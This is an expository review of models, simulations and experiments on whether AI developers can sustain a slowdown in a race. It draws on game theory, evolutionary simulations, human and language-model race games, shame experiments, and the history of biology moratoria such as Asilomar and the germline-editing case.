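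A round in this game is in effect the time a country needs to notice and respond to its rival's acceleration. The shorter that time, the less a country can gain by cheating.

### Keeping pace with safety

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse a race in which firms respond immediately. They wrote the paper after Amodei called in September for AI companies to "pace the frontier", and they ask when profit-maximising firms would do so without government intervention.

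Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can strike only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. The hazard, or the rate at which disaster strikes, is then either constant or rises with that firm's distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

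A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β, which is smaller than α. If both race, both profits therefore grow at rate α − β. If both pace, meaning that they move along the threshold at speed g, profits grow at only g(α − β), but without danger. Let r be the rate at which firms discount future profits, and let h be the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as costly as the actual one does. For two firms that start level on the threshold, all future profits are worth the following, per unit of current profit:

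- joint pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))
- joint racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + h)

Firms gain from joint pacing if h exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), the growth they give up by slowing down together. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because its rival does not slow down in return. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these cut-offs are 0.5 and 1.0 and divide the model into three regimes. The middle column of the table covers strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions. The last column applies the same profit formulas, with a constant hazard, to firms that must choose one pace permanently.

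| Effective hazard | Equilibria if firms can respond | Game if each firm chooses once |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only | Deadlock |
| Between 0.5 and 1.0 | Racing and pacing | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 1.0 | Pacing only | Stag hunt |

Low risk rules out pacing because the firms prefer to race. A firm that races from the threshold can guarantee itself at least the value of joint racing, whatever its rival does, and when risk is below the first cut-off, that is more than joint pacing offers. Risk is "low" relative to growth in profits, and the firms still race at a constant hazard of 0.4, which means a one-in-three chance of disaster within one unit of time. A disaster also costs the firms only their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about any of the harm to society.

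The middle regime matters most for the futility argument. Suppose r = 3 and the hazard is a constant 0.9. A firm that had to choose one pace permanently would get T = 0.417 for racing against a pacer, R = 0.4 for joint pacing, P = 0.345 for joint racing and S = 0.256 for pacing against a racer, which makes the choice a prisoner's dilemma. But a firm gets 0.417 only if its rival keeps pacing while the firm pulls ahead. A rival that can see this and respond will race too, so the firm that raced first gets 0.345 instead of the 0.4 it would have got by continuing to pace.

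Fudenberg and Koh prove a version that holds for a wide range of profit functions, as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. If firms follow grim trigger and see each other's moves immediately, permanent pacing is an equilibrium exactly when each firm prefers it to joint racing at every level of capability it would reach. So rivalry need not stop two firms from slowing down together if both want to.

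### What it costs to go first

Racing is also an equilibrium in the middle regime, and one firm cannot end it just by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9 in which the leader is on the threshold at capability 0.2 and the follower is at 0.1. If the leader races at once, its future profits are worth 0.3448 per unit of current profit. If it slows to speed g while the follower always races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time and the leader has to resume racing. The leader has then given up its lead for a short period of safety, and its future profits are worth only 0.3396 per unit of current profit.

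If the follower starts pacing once it has caught up, the leader's slowdown is worth about 0.370. Slowing down first therefore risks a loss of 1.5 per cent for a possible gain of 7 per cent, so the leader should slow down if it is more than about 17 per cent sure that its rival will reciprocate. The loss is small because the leader can start racing again. A firm that had to dissolve its research teams to prove its sincerity would need to be much surer of its rival.

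The leader lets the follower catch up because the follower will not pace from behind. Only the frontier creates danger in this model, so a firm below it can grow without adding to the risk and has no reason to hold back. The leader can either race to keep its lead, at the risk of disaster, or give up the lead so that its rival will pace beside it. A firm that cares only about profit may accept the second option. A government that shared Aschenbrenner's view of what a lead is worth would find that harder.

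A slowdown can also come too late. Capabilities above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause, so firms that have passed it still face risk while they wait for safety to catch up. With r = 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, two firms level with each other would wait only if they were less than about 0.06 units of capability above the threshold. If they were further above it, both would keep racing, even though they would have been willing to pace had they started at the threshold.

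Faster progress in safety lowers both cut-offs, because firms that keep pace with it give up less growth. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cut-offs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. In the LessWrong model, safer AI strengthened the motive to race, because safety research in that model lowers the risk of racing. In this one, it mainly raises the speed at which firms can develop without risk. Firms may still exceed that speed. When the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, a racing equilibrium can survive even if safety advances almost as fast as firms can.

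Cooperation between firms is not always safe. For some parameters in the middle regime, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which firms take turns developing beyond the threshold, and both earn more than they would from pacing.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies often have unreleased models. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between building a capability and deploying it. During the lag, rivals cannot see the capability, and it produces neither profit nor danger. A firm can therefore race in secret for a time L and build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. The rival then races too, but cannot close the gap.

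In the middle regime, if the hazard always stays below (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is at most L*. With the same α, β, g and r as before, L* is about 0.61 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.9. A firm that cheated with that lag would be earning 84 per cent more than by pacing by the time its rival's response reached the market. At a hazard of 0.6, L* is about 0.09, and a 9 per cent advantage is enough to tempt a firm to cheat. If the lag exceeds L*, the firms face something like a prisoner's dilemma, since both prefer joint pacing but each would gain by secretly abandoning it.

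Firms can therefore benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests frontier models, track a company's research from within. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors verify the figures. These measures make pacing possible but do not ensure it, because all firms racing remains an equilibrium whatever the lag.

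Faster detection can even do harm when firms doubt each other's motives. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper, considers firms that can stop but never restart, with danger coming only from further development. Each firm suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. A firm can stop now, hoping that its rival is doing the same, or race on until it learns that the rival has stopped. Faster detection makes waiting for that news more attractive, which undermines an agreement to stop together. It also makes stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival will follow sooner.

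In one of their examples, the effect that dominates depends on how quickly news arrives. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes three units of time to arrive on average, there is an equilibrium in which willing firms stop together. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. If it takes less than 0.6, stopping first becomes worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore destroy an agreement that a larger improvement would have secured. Neither paper models firms that have such doubts and can also resume, so whether the same is true of them is an open question. An easily reversible pause would presumably reduce the danger, because a firm that stopped first would lose less.

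### When a shared catastrophe restrains nobody

In these models, a greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion from a preemption game, in which each of two states decides when to deploy AGI and the first to do so takes the prize. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deployment, π the probability that the AI is safe and H the harm that each state suffers if it is not. The payoffs, if the winner takes everything, are

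- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)H − I
- waiting while the rival deploys: −(1 − π)H

The expected harm from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels. A state does better by deploying whenever πV exceeds I, however large H is.

Suppose that π = 0.8, I = 10 and H = 1,000. Each state will deploy if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but deployment is better than having no AGI only if the prize is worth more than 262.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because states there deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. Doubling H to 2,000 raises the upper limit to 512.5 and leaves the lower one at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe enlarges the region without deterring any state. Tan infers that "warning shots", limited disasters that alert people to the danger, would not slow the race unless they led to rules that changed the payoffs.

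The result comes from assuming that if one state waits, the other will deploy anyway, at the same moment and with the same risk. Tan defends this assumption by saying that it describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default, while Abraham and colleagues model an earlier stage. Tan also contrasts such a race with nuclear deterrence, in which a state that does not strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

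If waiting has any chance of preventing deployment, H no longer cancels out, and the size of the catastrophe affects the decision. If the prize in the example is worth 100, deploying first has an expected payoff of −130. Waiting has an expected payoff of −200q, where q is the probability that the rival deploys when the first state waits. The state should therefore wait if it is more than 35 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. With H = 2,000, it needs to be only 17.5 per cent sure.

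In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can reduce the danger in two ways that the states in Tan's model cannot. Slowing down while it leads keeps the frontier at a safe level, and its rival may reciprocate after catching up. Tan's assumption seems most plausible at the very end of a race, when a rival has a finished system and has decided to use it. It is much less plausible in the years before, when developers can see each other's progress and change course many times. Tan argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged, but in Fudenberg and Koh's middle regime a pause can last without any change in payoffs.

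UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes another model in which firms may keep racing even when the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. In that model, though, if one company can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors slow down too.

### More players and different beliefs

The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model are identical, agree about the hazard and know exactly where the safety threshold is. Nobody can currently measure such a threshold, and real developers might disagree about whether they had crossed it. As in the RAND example, one unworried player can be enough to start a race. If one firm believes the hazard is 0.3 and the other believes it is 0.9, the first will race constantly. The second will then race too, because slowing down against a constant racer is worthwhile only if the hazard is at least 1.0.

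Tan does consider different beliefs, and finds that they make matters worse. If a state thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, deploying first also forestalls the more dangerous system. Tan calls this added benefit the "saviour premium". It equals H multiplied by the difference in the probability of safety, so a larger catastrophe now speeds up the race. If a state in the example puts its own probability at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, the premium is 100, and the state will deploy even if the prize is worthless.

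There is less evidence on larger groups. Fudenberg and Koh write in the companion paper that their argument for stopping under perfect observation extends to more than two firms, and Tan asserts that the harm still cancels with any number of players. Neither analyses a race in which many developers can pause and resume. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) models several players who choose how tightly to restrict a risky technology before competing with it. If the players do not randomise, they all settle on the same level of restriction, and only the most reckless player's preferences determine which levels can last. If that holds for AI, persuading most developers would achieve little while one important developer remained unpersuaded.

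States do not fit either model well. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but their players maximise profit. Tan's players are states, but the model reduces everything they want to the monetary value of a prize and of a catastrophe. One could represent a state's fear of its rival by a larger β. Raising β from 1 to 1.5 lowers the first cut-off from 0.5 to 0.25, because each side gains more from the other's restraint. The second cut-off stays at 1.0. Fear of a rival can therefore make joint pacing easier to sustain, if each side can see what the other is doing.

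### Where disapproval enters

Neither model includes social disapproval, but it could easily be added to both. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a stigma that cut every AI firm's profits by the same percentage, regardless of the firm's speed, would not change the firms' choices, because it would multiply all payoffs by the same factor. It might still slow the race by making researchers scarce. If both firms' top speed fell from 1 to 0.8, the gap between the frontier and safety would grow at a rate of 0.3 instead of 0.5 while the firms raced.

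Disapproval changes firms' choices if it depends on what the firms do. Suppose a firm that races beyond the threshold loses recruits and customers, which reduces its profit growth rate by s. With a constant hazard, s has the same effect on the firm's decision as an equal increase in the hazard. At a hazard of 0.3, a sanction s of 0.2 would be enough to make pacing an equilibrium, and one above 0.7 would eliminate the racing equilibrium.

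Such a sanction would also make hidden progress less of a problem. At a hazard of 0.6, a sanction of 0.3 would raise the longest tolerable lag from 0.09 to 0.61, as long as the sanction began when the firm released its model. Customers can react that day, whereas a rival that has been pacing needs a further lag L to bring its response to market. But the public would have to recognise that the new model was beyond the threshold, which may be difficult if experts disagree.

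As in the one-shot games, disapproval that affects only one firm may lower its profits without slowing it down. At a hazard of 0.3, even a sanction of 0.6 would not stop a firm whose rival faced none, because the firm could not make the frontier safe if it alone slowed down.

In Tan's model, a sanction on both states would cancel out of each state's decision to deploy, as the catastrophe does, but a sanction on whichever state deploys first would raise the cost of deployment. In the earlier example, a sanction of 20 on the first deployer would raise the prize needed to trigger deployment from 12.5 to 37.5. Tan proposes a financial version, in which a developer posts collateral and forfeits it if it deploys without independent safety certification. The penalty applies whether or not a catastrophe follows, because nobody might be left to collect it after a catastrophe. Tan also suggests guaranteeing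 the loser a share of the prize. In this example, the share would have to be almost half to delay deployment until the two states' combined gains outweighed their combined risks. Disapproval alone would have to impose a penalty of 200 on the first deployer, twenty times the cost of deployment, to eliminate the suicide region.

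## Simulated and laboratory races, with and without punishment

The models so far assume that developers work out their best choices and expect their rivals to do the same. Companies may instead copy whichever competitor seems to be doing well. Evolutionary game theory models this kind of imitation, in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population without anyone having to make predictions.

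### Developers who imitate success

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulated 100 developers who race in pairs. In each round, a developer either pays for safety precautions and moves one step, or skips them and moves v steps, where v is greater than 1. The two split each round's revenue in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish takes a large prize. A developer that always skips precautions has a probability q of a setback that wipes out its earnings.

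Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and conditional developers start safe and then copy their rival's last move. From time to time, a developer compares its average payoff per round with another's and adopts the other's strategy with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is how much more the other earns. At β = 0 this probability is one half, and at high β developers nearly always copy whoever earns more. Developers also occasionally try a strategy at random.

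In a short race, the prize is much larger than the revenue from individual rounds. Payoffs per round can be measured in units of the prize divided by the number of rounds a safe developer needs to finish. Two safe developers share the prize, so each averages 0.5. Two unsafe ones finish v times as fast, so each averages v/2 unless it has a setback. When an unsafe developer races a safe one, the unsafe one takes the whole prize. If q is the chance of a setback, this gives T = (1 − q)v, R = 0.5, P = (1 − q)v/2 and S = 0.

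Developers earn more when all are safe than when all are unsafe if R > P, which means q > 1 − 1/v. But safe play is more likely to replace unsafe play than the reverse only if R + S > T + P, which means q > 1 − 1/(3v). The table uses v = 1.5.

| Risk of a setback | Game | Better for developers | Strategy that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Deadlock | All unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33–67% | Prisoner's dilemma | All safe | Unsafe |
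| 67–78% | Stag hunt | All safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Stag hunt | All safe | Safe |

Between 33 and 78 per cent, imitation makes the developers worse off. In the upper part of that range, universal safety is an equilibrium, but a population that starts out unsafe is unlikely to reach it, because a safe developer that meets an unsafe one gets nothing. With more than two teams in each race, the range widens, since one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones.

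The conditional strategy does not help in the short race because a developer using it falls behind in the first round. Copying its rival afterwards stops the gap from growing but doesn't close it. The unsafe developer still wins, and loses only some revenue to retaliation along the way. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model could restrain each other because they responded at once, but here the response comes a round late and the leader takes the whole prize.

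In a long race, revenue matters more than the distant prize. Han and colleagues set the revenue from each round at 4, the cost of precautions at 1 and v at 1.5. Two safe developers then earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn 2 each, before allowing for setbacks. If nobody catches unsafe work, their formulas imply that the always-safe strategy outcompetes the always-unsafe one only when q is above 64 per cent, while the conditional strategy does so when q is above 25 per cent. The conditional strategy's threshold is lower because an unsafe developer gains an advantage over a conditional rival for only one round, after which the rival matches its speed.

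Reciprocity can make developers more careful than is profitable, because two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones until q reaches 50 per cent. The 25 per cent figure also depends on the formulas' generous assumption that a conditional developer bears no risk of a setback when it turns unsafe in reply to its rival. If it bore the same risk as its rival, the figure would be 50 per cent.

The model also includes a simple form of public disapproval. In each round, customers may discover that a developer's work is unsafe and refuse to use its product, so it earns nothing that round. If the chance of this is 50 per cent, the always-safe strategy outcompetes the always-unsafe one in a long race, even when there is no risk of a setback. In a short race, the disapproval makes almost no difference, because a developer that has lost its customers can still win the prize. A firm that expects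 to reach AGI soon may therefore care little about a boycott.

### Developers who punish each other

The same four researchers later asked whether developers could restrain each other in the short race. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds a punisher, a developer that always takes precautions and slows down any rival that skips them, but also slows itself down by doing so. The paper's real-world examples are reporting misconduct to the authorities and the media, and refusing to collaborate. These make the punishment closer to shaming than anything in the models described so far.

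Suppose punishment reduces both developers' speeds by the same amount, k. The unsafe developer still wins but takes longer, so its average payoff per round falls. The formulas imply that punishers outcompete unsafe developers when q is above roughly 1 − 1/(3v − 2k). At v = 1.5, this threshold is 78 per cent without punishment, 67 per cent at k = 0.75 and 56 per cent at k = 1.125. At k = 1.5 neither developer finishes, and the threshold drops to 33 per cent, which removes the dilemma. Severe punishment therefore works in this race even if it slows the punisher as much as its target. In ordinary social dilemmas, according to Han and colleagues, punishment promotes cooperation only when it does the punisher little harm.

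A developer can win the race by punishing an unsafe rival if the punishment slows the rival much more than the punisher. For example, if it takes 0.1 from the punisher's speed and 1 from the rival's, their speeds become 0.9 and 0.5. The punisher wins even when the risk of a setback is low and all developers would earn more by skipping precautions, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. But they measure welfare by the developers' own average payoff, and if accidents also hurt the public, some of the slowdown is worthwhile.

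A norm that depends on punishers can also weaken. When nobody is unsafe, punishers and ordinary safe developers behave identically and earn the same, so ordinary safe developers can replace punishers by chance. Once few punishers remain, unsafe developers can spread again. In the intermediate range of risk, the simulated population cycles from unsafe developers to punishers to ordinary safe developers and back. Campaigners who made racing disreputable might face the same problem if people stopped enforcing the norm because nobody seemed to be breaking it.

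Han and colleagues also tried rewards, such as sharing staff or knowledge with safe rivals. A reward helps only if it adds more to the recipient's speed than it takes from the giver's. Developers that give rewards stay rare, because ordinary safe developers accept the help and give none, but they make it easier for safety to spread. Punishment usually reduces unsafe play at least as much as rewards do. Rewards did better in some cases where they slowed the giver considerably but helped the recipient much more, for example when they took 1.5 from the giver's speed and added 3 to the recipient's. Because rewards never suppress useful speed, Han and colleagues prefer them when the level of risk is unclear and recommend punishment when the risk is clearly high.

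In this model, only safe developers punish, and they are always right about who is unsafe. Real accusers can be mistaken, and a competitor may have its own reasons for slowing a rival down.

### People playing the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play a version of this race for money. They recruited 471 participants through the online research platform Prolific, and 340 completed the experiment. The average age was about 28, and 44 per cent were South African.

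Each participant played a company racing against one anonymous competitor. Choosing Safe moved a player 1 step, while choosing Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more in every round. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a winning or tied player then risked a setback, which would cost them all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

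| Maximum risk | Expected units each if both always play Safe | Expected units each if both always play Unsafe | Unsafe choices from round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted, in a plan registered in advance, that people would play Safe more often at 90 per cent than at 60, but they did not. The effect size, Cohen's d (the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation), was −0.03. Players' willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict Unsafe choices either.

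The experimenters added the 10 per cent group later. Its members chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the other two groups, with effect sizes of 0.34 and 0.32, both only just statistically significant. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group but only 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. The differences were no longer significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, and allowed for players in a pair influencing each other.

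The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analyses that the experimenters ran after these results. The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In another analysis, which allowed for each pair's general tendency towards Unsafe play, the figure was 1.3 and just short of statistical significance, so some of the apparent copying may reflect lasting differences between pairs.

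The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this effect was barely significant, and only when the analysis also controlled for the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. The title's claim therefore fits careful players who are falling behind better than it fits all players who are behind.

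If people do copy their rivals, disapproval that makes one developer more careful could make its rival more careful too. The experiment did not test this, because players had no way to punish or expose anyone. They could respond to an unsafe rival only by choosing Safe or Unsafe themselves.

### Language models playing the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, while the models ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 also chose it less often than people, at 22 and 33 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano was closest to the human rate, at 54 per cent.

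Each model also played much more uniformly than the human group. Pham and colleagues clustered the sequences of play and found eleven common patterns. The human group used all eleven, but Claude Opus 5 used only two, and 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three.

Some models responded to risk far more than people did. Gemini 3 Flash always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, but only 54 per cent of the time when it was 90 per cent. Over the same range, Claude Opus 5 went from almost always choosing Unsafe to almost never choosing it, while GPT-5-nano's choices barely changed. Pham and colleagues found that the rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but it predicted almost nothing about GPT-5-nano's choices.

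The wording of the prompt could matter more than the game. Pham and colleagues sometimes added a description of the company's executive, at one of six levels from very cautious to very bold. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, human players' attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played.

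It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the game correctly only 22 per cent of the time. They do not report the same test for the seven models they compared with people. A researcher using language models to stand in for AI companies could get almost any level of recklessness by choosing a different model or rewriting the prompt, so these results are poor evidence about how companies behave.

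### Experiments on shame

Psychologists and economists have tested shame in a simpler setting, the public-goods game, which is a prisoner's dilemma with several players. Each player decides how much money to put into a common pool, and the experimenter increases the total and divides it equally among all players. The group earns most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their own money.

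For *Shame and honour drive cooperation* (2011), Jacquet, Hauert and colleagues recruited 180 first-year science students at the University of British Columbia to play in 30 groups of six. Each student received 12 Canadian dollars and, under a pseudonym, could contribute $1 or nothing in each of 12 rounds. In ten groups, the experimenters announced at the start that after round 10 the two least generous players would have to stand before the others and write their real names under the words "I donated least". In ten other groups, the two most generous players would do the same under "I donated most". The remaining ten groups stayed anonymous. Members of a group came from the same class and played early in the term, so they knew they would keep meeting.

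Over the first ten rounds, groups under threat of shame contributed an average of $33.80 out of a possible $60, 53 per cent more than the $22.10 average in the anonymous groups. The prospect of honour raised contributions by 48 per cent. The size of these effects is uncertain because there were only ten groups of each kind. For the effect of shame, the published averages and standard deviations imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about $1 to $23 per group.

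The threat of exposure raised contributions across the group, not only among the players most likely to be exposed. Jacquet and colleagues exposed players who had given about $3 each, not significantly more than the $2.40 given by the least generous players in the honour groups. Since somebody always comes last, even a fairly generous player could fear exposure. A public ranking of AI developers by safety might put similar pressure on firms in the middle.

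The effect faded once the threat was over. Contributions in the shame groups fell significantly between rounds 10 and 12, while those in the honour groups held up. In the last round, the exposed players gave 15 cents on average and the others in their groups gave 34 cents. The exposed players had been the least generous all along, so exposure may not have made them give less, but it didn't make them generous. A campaign that has already condemned a firm may have little left to threaten it with, unless the firm can regain its reputation by changing its behaviour.

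Later experiments support the effect of shame more consistently than that of honour. *Recognizing contributors* (Samek and Sheremeta, 2014) found that identifying only the lowest contributors to a public good worked as well as identifying everyone, while identifying only the highest did not raise contributions. However, *Selective Recognition* (Samek and Sheremeta, 2015) found that for charitable donations, naming only the highest or only the lowest donors had the strongest effect. Recognition may work even if people don't think others are looking closely. In *Visibility of Contributors and Cost of Information* (Samak and Sheremeta, 2013), recognising all contributors still raised contributions when players had to pay to see who had given what, although they looked less than ten per cent of the time.

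The threat of shame may also work differently from shame itself. *The Role of Self-Blaming Moral Emotions in Major Depression* describes experiments by de Hooge and colleagues on how guilt and shame affect cooperation. Guilt made selfish people more cooperative, and there was no sign that shame made anyone less cooperative. The results are weak support for condemning people after they have acted, but they give no reason to expect a backlash.

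### From classmates to companies

These experiments are stronger evidence that disapproval can change people's behaviour than that it can change an AI company's. In the study by Jacquet and colleagues, the threat of shame led each student to contribute about $2 more over ten rounds, and the students got some of that back from the shared pool. Nobody can extrapolate from that amount to decisions that put a researcher's salary at stake, let alone a company's expected profit from AGI. In the notation of the first section, the experiments show that the sanction s is greater than zero, but not whether it is large enough to outweigh greed or fear.

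The audience also matters. Fries (2023), in *Replication Report*, reanalysed experiments by Butera and colleagues in which people did a task to earn money for charity. The chance that others would see their scores raised output by 13 to 14 per cent in each of three samples, compared with 16 to 23 per cent for paying them personally. Fries found two small coding errors that did not alter the conclusions. But the samples differed in how much participants would pay to have their scores revealed or hidden, with students in a Boston University class the most sensitive to recognition and people recruited online the least.

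This fits the distinction between researchers and firms. A researcher who will see the same colleagues at conferences for years is much like a student in that class. A firm has no equivalent group of peers, though its executives and staff do, and its customers may or may not care. We need field evidence, such as the workplace safety studies discussed below, to tell whether publicity changes what firms do.

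The students also agreed, or at least understood, that giving least was bad, whereas AI developers do not agree that going fast is wrong. Someone who accepts Aschenbrenner's argument may regard racing as a duty and accept criticism as a consequence. A public screen showed exactly which students had given least, but outsiders cannot see most of what an AI developer does, so they may shame the wrong firm, or the one that discloses most.

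The race experiment has the opposite weakness. It includes competition and a cost to recklessness, but a setback hurt only the reckless player. People who played Unsafe at a maximum risk of 90 per cent were gambling with about £2 of their own and had two minutes for each decision. A company has lawyers, analysts and a board, so it might calculate better. It would also be gambling with other people's safety, which could make it more or less cautious.

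None of these experiments allowed an outsider to replace a player who held back. A student who gave more to the pool did not lose their place to a less generous one, and a player who chose Safe faced the same rival until the end. Testing the claim that restraint is futile would require spare players who could replace anyone who slowed down or left.

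## Biologists' moratoria on recombinant DNA, germline editing and mirror life

If one laboratory declines to do an experiment, another can do it and publish first. Even so, biologists have asked one another three times to hold back: in 1974 from combining DNA in certain ways, in 2015 from editing embryos that will become children, and in 2024 from creating mirror-image bacteria.

### Recombinant DNA

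In the early 1970s, researchers learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. Some worried that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and infect people. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who had already postponed one of his own experiments, discussed the problem with a small group of colleagues at MIT in April 1974. That July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists to defer two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these were experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Most other work with recombinant DNA could continue.

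The eleven signatories could not punish anyone who ignored them, except through the disapproval of colleagues. But they included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the technique and so were giving up part of their own lead. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records protests from many scientists, but describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Since nobody inspected laboratories, this probably means only that no violation became known.

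The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, Berg and two colleagues brought some 150 scientists to the Asilomar conference centre in California, where the group agreed that most of the deferred work could go ahead under containment. Experiments that seemed more dangerous would require more secure laboratories and bacteria less able to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into detailed rules in June 1976.

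The organisers meant the pause to be short. They had asked for time to assess a risk, with a conference to end the wait, and many of those who waited were keen to do the experiments. The historian Luis Campos told Ornes (2026), in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, that Nobel laureates argued on both sides at Asilomar, and that the participants did not start establishing guidelines until the lawyers present mentioned liability.

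Before Asilomar, no law or grant condition prohibited the deferred experiments, so the pause is fairly good evidence that professional opinion alone can stop scientists for a few months. The evidence isn't perfect, because most American biologists depended on NIH grants and could guess that the agency would take an interest. From 1976, laboratories that broke the rules risked losing their funding, which makes it much harder to tell how much disapproval contributed to compliance.

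Nobody seems to have taken over the deferred work, partly because of how science rewards people. A biologist who did a forbidden experiment in 1974 would have wanted credit for it, but publishing it would have revealed the breach to the colleagues who give credit. By withholding that credit, they could remove most of the temptation T. This mechanism is weaker when there is money to be made. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) noted that the technique had no practical application yet. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech a year later, and several laboratories were soon competing to clone the gene for insulin. In 1977, one of them, at the University of California, San Francisco, used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved one.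 This is only one case, but it suggests that compliance was harder once laboratories were competing for something valuable.

### Edited embryos

Editing an embryo's DNA can change the germline, meaning that any descendants inherit the change. CRISPR, a method of cutting DNA at a chosen place, made such editing cheap after 2012. In October 2015, a UNESCO bioethics panel called for a moratorium on it, warning that it could "renew eugenics", according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *UNESCO bioethics panel calls for moratorium on human genome editing* (2015). Two months later, the organisers of an international summit, chaired by David Baltimore, who had signed the Berg letter, declared that it would be irresponsible to create edited children until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society had reached a broad consensus. A committee of the US National Academies wrote in 2017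 that trials might eventually be acceptable for serious inherited diseases if there were no reasonable alternative. So the norm before 2018 was not to create edited children yet, which left some room for disagreement about when it would become acceptable.

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, decided that the moratorium on germline editing had ended. He edited embryos to disable a gene called CCR5, which HIV usually needs to enter cells. The fathers had HIV, but fertility clinics already had a safe way to keep them from passing it on, so the experiment did not meet even the more permissive American criteria. One patient gave birth to twin girls in 2018, and another gave birth to one child in 2019.

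Almost everyone in the field immediately condemned He Jiankui's experiment. More than a hundred Chinese scientists signed a letter calling it crazy, his university dismissed him, and no journal published his paper on the twins. In December 2019, a Shenzhen court convicted him of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. It gave two colleagues lighter sentences.

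He Jiankui had not kept the project entirely secret. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford researcher, heard in February 2018 that He planned to implant edited embryos, and later said he had told He how reckless this was. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of a pregnancy by email that April. Mello replied that he disapproved and did not want further news, but he remained an adviser until the story broke. Stanford later cleared Porteus and two colleagues of misconduct. None of these scientists told the public, and they had no obvious body to tell. They resemble the ordinary safe developers in Han and colleagues' simulations, who follow a norm themselves but leave punishment to others. Baltimore called the affair a failure of self-regulation.

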